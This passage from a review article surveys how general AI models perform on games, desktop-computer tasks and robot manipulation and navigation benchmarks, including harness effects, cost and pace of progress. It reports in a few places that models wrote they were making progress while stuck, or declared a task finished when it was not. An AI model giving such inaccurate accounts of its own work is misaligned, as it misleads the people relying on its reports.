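Lack of training explains much of the gap on tasks that a model can practise. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5 on VAGEN's tasks, and trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) perform movements that most general models could not. Practice teaches a model what a command does and when to issue it, information that image descriptions seldom contain. The evidence that these gains carry over to new tasks is much weaker, and they can depend on objects staying where they were during training.

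Robot training can also damage abilities that the VLM already had. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same VLM, PaliGemma, whose attention follows a named object when it moves. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 and π0-FAST lost this ability during general robot training, before they were trained on LIBERO, while π0.5 kept it. The loss is avoidable, but these models differ in too many ways to tell what prevented it. Guo and colleagues note that a newer model, π0.7, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more diverse data with more context. Further training can also reduce performance on earlier tasks. When Hou and Zhao added 16 new tasks to the 40 original ones, π0.5's success rate on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

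## Games and computer tasks

Games and office software don't require a model to control a robot, so they show how much of the gap remains when the model only has to press a key or click. They also let researchers change the harness without changing the task, and some of these changes have moved a model's score by more than 60 points out of 100.

### What a harness can add

A harness can take over almost any part of playing a game. It can describe the screen in text, so that the model doesn't have to interpret a picture. Wang and colleagues found that this alone can help GPT-5 a great deal in VisGym. The harness can also keep an up-to-date map, so that the model doesn't have to track its own position, and a pathfinding program can choose every step of the route. Stored notes preserve conclusions that would otherwise drop out of the prompt. If the model can run code, it can search through thousands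 of move sequences instead of reasoning about a few in words. Pausing the game while the model thinks removes the need to be quick.

A high score with notes is better evidence of the model's own ability than a high score with a pathfinding program, because the notes contain only what the model worked out earlier, while the program contains a skill its programmers supplied.

### From near zero to finished games

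Two game benchmarks from 2025 differed in how much information they gave models. BALROG provided detailed feedback on the state of each game. Models had some success with the simpler games but struggled with the complex ones, especially when they had to decide from images. VideoGameBench, which used 23 commercial games, provided only the raw screen, a short description of the controls and a goal such as defeating the final boss. Models could walk around, use menus and win simple fights, but success rates were close to 0%. Triebel and colleagues argue that BALROG's feedback made the games artificially easy, and that VideoGameBench withheld the manual a human player would have had, so its near-zero scores don't show why the models failed.

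Early attempts at Pokémon also depended on outside help. According to *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent from the startup nunu.ai won the third of eight badges in Pokémon Emerald with a pathfinding algorithm and some human intervention. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. Claude Fable 5 also finished the game from screenshots, according to Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents.

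These runs show that later models needed less help, but not how much the help had improved performance, because the model, the game and the harness all changed from run to run. FireRed is also an old game with many published walkthroughs, which may have been in the models' training data.

### A 3D game from pixels alone

*PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the game fixed and varied the harness. It used Pokémon Legends: Z-A, a recent 3D game in which the player turns the camera freely. The models saw only images, while a separate program read the game's memory to check whether they had succeeded. The 30 tasks come from ten quests, such as finding a hotel's owner, each with three versions of the instructions: the goal alone, the goal with steps, or steps with visual cues such as "behind the reception desk". The study dates from April 2026, so its models are older than those that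 finished FireRed.

| Average success rate | Steps with visual cues | Steps | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.4% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.5% | 74.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 60.0% | 37.2% | 46.1% |

Descriptions of what to look for helped Qwen but hurt Gemini, which succeeded in 4 of 20 navigation attempts with them and 14 of 20 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the descriptions distracted Gemini. When given only the goal, GPT-5.2 and Gemini completed every task of interacting with people or objects, but fewer than half of the navigation tasks.

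Models often walked into an obstacle and failed to get away from it. They succeeded less often when more of their moves had no effect (correlations between −0.52 and −0.65). GPT-5.2 sorted the failures by comparing each model's written reasoning with its movements. In most of their failures, the Qwen models were stuck but wrote that they were making progress. GPT-5.2 itself usually wrote that it was stuck but chose moves that didn't free it. All the models also sometimes saw the target but failed to approach or use it properly, for example by pressing the button from too far away. The sorting is approximate, since it agreed only moderately with human judgements on a sample of 100 episodes.

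Zhang and colleagues then intervened whenever GPT-5.2 had made three ineffective moves in a row. Telling the model that it was stuck lowered its success rate from 58.7% to 43.3%. Moving it back three steps raised the rate to 62.2%. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is recovering from such traps rather than planning. The small gain from moving the model back doesn't support so strong a claim. It could be due to chance, and if traps were the main cause of failure, escaping them should have helped more. However, the model could get stuck in the same place again after being moved back, so the test may understate the effect of traps.

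The choice of images had larger effects:

| Images given to GPT-5.2 | Navigation | Interaction | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | 30.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Current and previous view | 35.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Current, left and right views | 20.0% | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| All four | 31.7% | 93.3% | 51.1% |

The previous view, which shows what the last action did, never lowered success. The side views nearly doubled success at interaction but made navigation worse. No single set of images was best for everything, so even a harness that supplies only images can favour one kind of task over another.

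Regularly reviewing recent actions and storing lessons from them raised Gemini's success rate from 58.7% to 65.9%, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 or the two Qwen models tested. This method seems to help only models that can draw the right lessons from what happened.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 rules out walkthroughs. Its 135 games are new, and the player receives neither rules nor a goal and has to discover both by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, compares the number of actions a model needs for each level, $a$, with the number a good human player needed, $h$:

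$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for a level, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%, which is about the point where the harness stops it. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only the first level of every game, in as many actions as the human, would score 6.7%. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Models were therefore failing even most of the introductory levels, or taking far more actions than the human to finish them.

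The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs from spring 2026. The models usually identified an action's effect, such as rotating an object, but not its purpose. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. They sometimes won a level by luck and carried a false rule into the next. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but didn't commit to it.

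Part of this failure may have come from the harness. When OpenAI examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each game frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, and after a hundred actions the model had lost more than half of what it had seen.

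OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning and replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long, a process called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard harness without provider-specific settings. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both kinds of harness.

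In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at every level of reasoning effort on games that it keeps private:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, Astra hardly needed to reason before each move. It gained 61 points even with reasoning switched off. At that setting it should have had no private reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came from better handling of the history. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This may be because the standard harness carries the model's visible reply forward, and a model that can't reason privately may write its reasoning there.

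In the November results, the harness changed which model came first. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists best scores of 100% for Astra and 97.7% for Fable.

These scores provide little evidence about vision, because the models in these harnesses received each frame as text, with a symbol for each cell's colour. Other harnesses use images. One prize-winning agent could choose among a picture of the board, the grid of symbols and a tool for zooming in, and ARC Prize reports that the agent's developers credited part of their gains to combining images and text.

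The results do provide evidence about belief states, world models and exploration. With the adapted harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A general model can therefore discover unfamiliar rules, keep track of a changing situation and plan in it about as efficiently as people, if it can read the situation exactly and remember what it has worked out. This is also easier in the games than in most physical tasks, because nothing changes until the player acts, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

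### Ability revealed or work replaced

A large gain from a harness can mean that the model already had the ability, or that the harness did the part the model couldn't do. Both happen in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation published a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, which takes no ability from the model. It did this to show how little a score on those games proves.

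Harnesses that people design around particular games fall in between. The foundation had researchers build some around three public games and then tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while in another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation takes the success as proof that reading the grid was not what held models back, but the results show this only for the first game. The contrast suggests that the harness's designers had supplied a strategy that happened to fit only the first game.

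OpenAI's two settings preserve what the model itself saw and thought without supplying any strategy, and they apply to any long task. They also make the comparison with people fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking. The better explanation for the effect of these settings is that the standard harness understated the model's ability. Most of the improvement between July and September, however, came from the model. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder private ones. Choosing what to write down is also a skill, and Astra was free to keep any notes it liked on the standard harness.

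Tools for running code are harder to classify. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness and no screenshots, compared with 30.2% with the standard harness, though the higher score probably comes from the public games. When GPT-6 Astra had access to code in another harness, it wrote its own maze solver, added rules for combat and patrolling guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. The model had to understand the game to write the solver, but the computer then did the searching. This is fair evidence of what the model can do with a computer, but weaker evidence of what it could do without running code. The people who tested the games had no code tools or scratch pad.

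### Work on a computer

Models no longer need much help reading the screen for everyday computer tasks. OSWorld, a test from 2024, consists of tasks in real desktop software that take about two minutes each. According to its abstract, quoted by LLM Stats, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model 12.2%, mainly because models struggled to locate things on the screen and didn't know how to use the software well enough. XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, later fixed more than 300 problems in it and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, working from the screen alone, without a text list of its elements or the ability to run code. The best system of any kind reached 90.2%. The human score comes from the original version, so the comparison is only approximate.

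The successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, find an employee number in an old report, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes what it should claim. A program checks the final result of each task on an average of 27 points. Two people worked through every task to confirm that it was possible, but this does not measure how often people succeed.

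In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available credit. It earned an average of about 43% of the credit on tasks it didn't complete. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and earned 49.5%. Partial scores rose quickly, and by September Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimated from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, less than half the human median. Complete success remains much rarer. Steel.dev lists completion rates of 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

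Changes to the harness made much less difference here than in ARC-AGI-3. Letting Opus 4.8 issue several actions at a time raised its completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6%, a gain of about two tasks. GPT-5.5 did no better with 500 steps than with 150. Neither change gave the models new information or a better memory, so a different harness might still help more.

Models now fail less often by clicking in the wrong place. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that models carried out single actions well, but dropped requirements they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. Models did worst on tasks that depended on facts missing from the instructions, on many items at once, or on records that contradicted each other. All these problems were worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed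 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

The models also spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them. The researchers expect more monitoring and repair to bring large gains, but their data can't confirm this, because the extra effort would help only if it led the models to notice more of their mistakes.

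## Whole tasks on robots

To clear a table, a robot has to find objects, remember them, predict the effects of its movements, carry out those movements and correct them, all in one episode. Success rates on whole tasks therefore measure the combined effect of the separate weaknesses.

Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, tested how well language models could steer a robot vacuum cleaner around an office to carry out parts of a request to deliver butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models gave simple commands such as driving to a place, and the robot had no arm, so clumsy grasping cannot explain the difference.

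### What changed in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The announcement focused on computer use, and its examples included designs for a circuit board and a car transmission. According to Williams, this skill with three-dimensional objects made people wonder whether Astra could also control robots. An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and the result was very good after five attempts.

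Earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions for other software to carry out. Astra could specify the exact positions a gripper had to reach, and it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark of two-armed tasks, ahead of dedicated robot models such as π0.5. But it paused for seconds before each movement. "Currently it's not very useful," Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You told Williams, though he added that its abilities had shocked people in the field.

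### Ten tasks for a humanoid

Artificial Analysis tested models on physical arms in October 2026 and on a simulated humanoid in November. The humanoid has to walk, look around with a camera in its head and use two three-fingered hands. Each model gets five practice runs at a task, then attempts it in ten new scenes. The room, lighting and layout change every time, and so do details such as which melody to play or which shelf to use. Failed episodes can earn partial credit. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

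| | Episodes completed (of 100) | Score (of 100) | Average credit for a failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 | 22 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but its results varied sharply between tasks. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings, and walking to a goal without moving a package, which every other model also did every time. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

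The models failed nearly every attempt at two of those six tasks, the dishwasher and the laundry. No model finished the laundry task with a single item in the washing machine. Astra's success with the conveyor shows that a general model can sometimes do precise fitting, at least after practice with a rigid part.

### One model on many benchmarks

Three large studies tested the original GPT-6 Astra on existing robot benchmarks. One of them, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), used five simulated benchmarks. Astra specified how far to move and rotate the robot's hands, without help from a trained robot policy.

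| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | A leading trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Kitchen tasks with altered scenes | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two-armed tasks | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | Tasks with touch sensors | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | Memory, precision and long tasks | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | A humanoid with fingered hands | 19.0% | 60.5% |

To save money, Zhou and colleagues ran only 10 or 20 attempts per task, fewer than the benchmarks prescribe. Ten attempts show little about any one task, but the RoboTwin average covers 500 episodes, which gives it a margin of error of about 4 points. Some of the trained policies also scored close to their published results when the researchers retested them with fewer attempts.

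The paper describes Astra's results as zero-shot, meaning that Astra was not trained on the tasks, but its prompt included demonstrations of them. Comparing Astra with the trained policies is still reasonable, since they had learned from demonstrations too.

Zhou and colleagues also grouped the 164 tasks by what they demand. Astra succeeded in 73% of episodes that depend on understanding the task and 36% of those that depend on precision. The difference is partly because nearly half of the precision episodes come from RoboCasa GR1, which contributes none to the other group. Within each of the four benchmarks that contain both kinds of task, Astra still did better on understanding, but by a smaller margin of 14 to 29 points.

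The conditions of a test can matter more than the choice of model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports these success rates for RoboDojo:

| What GPT-6 Astra had | Success |
|---|---|
| The instruction and the usual number of steps | 15.6% |
| Demonstrations as well | 29.7% |
| Demonstrations and movements proposed by π0.5 | 54.2% |
| Demonstrations and up to ten times the usual steps | 81.9% |

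Astra's success rate of 29.7% within the usual limit is close to the 26.9% that Zhou and colleagues found. The 81.9% rate measures how often it succeeds when it can keep trying. With the longer limit, Astra completed about three quarters of the episodes it had not finished within the usual one, so many of its failures were recoverable. But the simulator pauses while the model thinks, so extra attempts carry no penalty. The longer episodes took more than three hours each on average.

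The success rate also depends on which tasks are chosen. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra completed 49 of 50 attempts at ten RoboLab tasks, most of which involved picking up a described object with one arm and putting it somewhere. In the larger study, its success on RoboLab was only moderate.

### Demonstrations that help and mislead

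Zhou and colleagues varied the demonstrations on five hard LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 50 attempts in each condition. All the demonstrations showed the same task in a slightly different scene.

| Demonstration | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| First and last images | 46% |
| A series of images | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Recorded movements and a series of images | 82% |
| Recorded movements, images and written steps | 86% |

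Astra seemed to do worse when shown only images of the beginning and end of a successful attempt. The researchers suggest that such images can confuse the model when the demonstrated scene differs from the current one. The drop could also be due to chance, though the gain from the full demonstration is unlikely to be.

One task shows why images alone were not enough. Astra had to take a bowl out of a drawer, but without a demonstration it chose a different bowl on top of the cabinet. With images, it chose the right bowl but tried to reach in from a direction the cabinet blocked. With written steps, it found a workable approach.

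Touch readings were also more useful as text than as pictures. On five tasks with touch sensors, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone, 30% with added pictures from the sensors and 50% when it received the measured forces as numbers. For depth, the picture helped more. A depth map raised success from 47.5% to 67.5%, while a tool that gave the exact position of any chosen point raised it to 60%, though with 40 attempts per condition this difference could be chance. In the Embody suite, a similar pointing tool had helped far more than a depth map.

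Zhou and colleagues designed 36 scenes to test movement with as little ambiguity as possible. The scenes had simple goals but awkward geometry. One, for example, required turning a long bar to pass it through a narrow opening. Astra succeeded in four scenes without demonstrations and in 18 with them. In one failure, it carried a mango towards the right place but knocked over a vase on the way.

### Routes and stops

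The Galbot Team also tested navigation, with one forward-facing camera and no map or position. In the two tests based on written directions, R2R and RxR, Astra had to stop within 3 metres of the goal. In the other two, MP3D and HM3D, it had to find a kind of object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar building. A standard score for such tests is success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

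Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ is the distance travelled. A successful walk twice as long as the shortest route counts as half a success.

| | Successes (of 50) | SPL | Stopped in the wrong place | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R (directions) | 39 | 65.3% | 11 | 0 |
| RxR (directions) | 46 | 77.3% | 4 | 0 |
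| MP3D (object search) | 28 | 22.4% | 12 | 10 |
| HM3D (object search) | 41 | 43.7% | 4 | 5 |

Astra succeeded more often than every dedicated navigation model in the comparison, although two of those models had to use a different camera set-up from the one their developers intended. Its successful routes were much less efficient when it had to search without directions. Their average efficiency, calculated by dividing SPL by the success rate, was 84% in both tests with directions but only 53% and 40% in the searches.

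Astra stopped in the wrong place in 31 of its 46 failures. It could interpret an instruction, recognise a landmark and give a plausible reason for its next move. But it had trouble linking what it saw to a particular location, checking whether it had arrived, and using its search history to change course.

### General models against trained policies

*RoboColiseum* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark of the same name, with separate tracks for instruction following (ten tasks), spatial reasoning (eight) and manipulation (ten). A robustness track changes conditions such as the lighting, camera position or wording. Huang and colleagues compared four general models with the leading trained policies, scoring them by the share of each task's steps that the robot completed.

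| | Type | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Trained policy | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Trained policy | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
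| DM0.5 | Trained policy | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Trained policy | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 | 65.0 |

The overall ranking is the least informative part of the table because it combines opposite results. Three of the four general models beat every listed policy on instructions and spatial reasoning, but all four trailed every policy on manipulation by at least 16 points. Each model ran each case only once, so the 0.3-point difference between Opus and Astra is not meaningful.

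Manipulation also involves several different skills. All four general models scored between 0.68 and 0.86 out of 1 at opening a door, but no more than 0.20 at clearing a desk. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor understanding of how to handle particular objects. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Some failures had causes other than missing knowledge. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they repeatedly failed to grip the rims and ran out of steps.

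In the Galbot Team's tests of a mobile robot in simulated kitchens, the trained policy π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 25 episodes on single tasks from its training, and Astra succeeded in 7. On longer tasks outside π0.5's training, Astra succeeded in 14 of 25 episodes and π0.5 in 1. Astra's successes on these longer tasks fell to 9 of 25 when it could use π0.5 as a tool. A trained policy apparently helps with tasks from its training but can reduce success on others.

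### Real robots

Simulated results carry over to physical robots best when the object is rigid and its exact position matters little. In September 2026, RoboCurve tested GPT-6 Astra on a pair of real arms. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 also failed at fine precision, and that each run cost $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Fable.

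Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast in October on a wheeled robot with two arms, and a single demonstration made a large difference:

| | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pick up a mango too long for the gripper | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
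| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

Many failures came from not planning one movement ahead. For example, Astra gripped a block well but turned the wrist so far inward that the joint reached its limit before the block was over the cup. In the pouring task, it sometimes kept trying to grasp the objects inside the cup, which the gripper could not reach. After seeing a demonstration, it tipped the cup instead.

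*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tests GPT-6-Astra on eight physical robots without demonstrations. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts on one arm and failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts on three robots. In a navigation and search task, it succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts.

Physical robots also make it hard to improve the chance of success by taking more time. Touching the table too hard can trigger a safety stop that ends the attempt. One robot's torso overheated in both of its attempts to collect flowers. Another robot's finger joints stalled during repeated grasps, and its hand reached the 62°C limit that Astra had set for itself.

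Astra can still outperform ordinary robot software when a task requires judgement about what it sees. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests at the data company Toloka in which a two-armed robot had to select the right object. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts and a conventional control program in 30%. On an easier version of the task, Astra succeeded in only 25% of attempts when it had to choose ready-made movements from text descriptions.

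The newest results come from Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks that the robotics company XDOF runs on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, completed 41.2%. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt, a task other models had failed in all 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects models to master the whole test soon.

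### Failures that recur

Soft objects remain difficult to handle, but Ember-0's progress with a T-shirt shows that they are no longer impossible. Every model in the humanoid test that same month failed at laundry, so this progress is not yet a general ability to handle cloth.

Handling an object is harder than reaching for it, especially when the points of contact have to change during the movement. In one of the Galbot Team's tests, a robot hand already held a cylinder and had to keep turning it at a set speed. A small network trained for this task kept the cylinder at the right angle 77% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0.5% of the time. With a rectangular block, Astra never dropped the object but turned it too slowly. Rotating an object in one hand requires some fingers to let go and find a new hold while others support the weight, but Astra mostly kept its original grip.

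Precision has improved fastest. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but in the next three months, the odds that the leading system would outscore a fixed rival on them rose 21-fold. GPT-6 Astra's low scores on insertion tasks may therefore soon be out of date.

Models also misjudge whether they have finished a task, in both navigation and manipulation. More steps do not help a model that cannot tell which condition is still unmet. In one Galbot test, Astra had to stand an egg upright and declared success while the egg lay on its side. In a simulated jigsaw task from the larger study, Astra reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, although the episode had not ended. It then kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart again.

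Slowness also causes failures when the surroundings keep changing. In the larger study's simulated flat, time continues while the model computes its next action. Astra was monitoring an egg in a pan and correctly chose to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but by the time it did so, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred. Slowness is an even bigger problem when the model has to generate whole-body movement. In the Galbot Team's obstacle course, 30 seconds of walking required 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing. The robot still stopped more than 6 metres from the goal, which a dedicated walking system reached in 13 seconds.

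### Pace, time and cost

Playground measures progress by the odds that the best available system outscores π0, the leading robot model of October 2024, on the same benchmark. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks from September to late November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months.

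The faster pace depends heavily on two releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 rating points within eight days and so multiplied the odds by five. Dedicated robot models followed the slower trend.

The best general model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on the real robots of RoboDojo-RC. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees. These figures include failed attempts. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost per completed task is

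$$\frac{c}{p}$$

so an attempt costs about $11.50 and takes about three minutes. Playground projects that if the recent pace holds for another year, the best system will complete nine in ten of these tasks, at about $12 and three minutes each. The whole saving comes from failing less, without any attempt becoming faster or cheaper. At the slower two-year pace, the best system would complete about a quarter. With less than three months of rapid progress to extrapolate from, either projection could be far off.

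Costs elsewhere vary with the amount of reasoning the model does. Toropov puts the cost of an episode at about $5. On a set of LIBERO tasks that GPT-6 Astra almost always completed, each episode still took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost roughly one dollar. On RoboDojo, at the usual step limit, Astra averaged 55 minutes of computing time per episode for 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion.

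### Whether general models will replace specialised ones

The case for specialised models rests on reliability and speed. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 and reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In April, the company Generalist announced GEN-1, which reached 99% reliability on tasks such as folding boxes, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). The developers chose these tasks, so the figures cannot be compared with scores on benchmarks that combine many kinds of difficulty. But a factory needs such reliability on a few repeated jobs, and a system that fails more than half the time on varied tasks cannot replace a specialised model there.

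Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics. It is too slow, reacts badly to sudden changes, and is too large to run on a robot, which would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Higher success rates do not resolve these objections, which concern where the model runs and how quickly it responds.

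Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks that one large model could eventually both reason well and produce good movements. The results on unfamiliar tasks support him, since general models can often do work for which nobody has collected demonstrations. General models also held the top two places in Playground's index in November 2026. But if Playground is right that the leading labs now train their models specifically for robots, part of this success comes from that training.

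The two kinds of model can also share the work. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for manipulation tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has been hidden. GPT-6 Astra chooses each subgoal, π0.5 carries it out, and a small VLM checks whether it is complete. Because π0.5 keeps the robot moving without waiting for Astra, an episode needs fewer than four calls to the large model and takes 81 seconds on average. The system succeeds in 79% of episodes, 35 percentage points more than the best published system that had no access to the correct subgoals. This division of labour addresses much of the objection about speed, but it still relies on a trained policy that can perform each movement.
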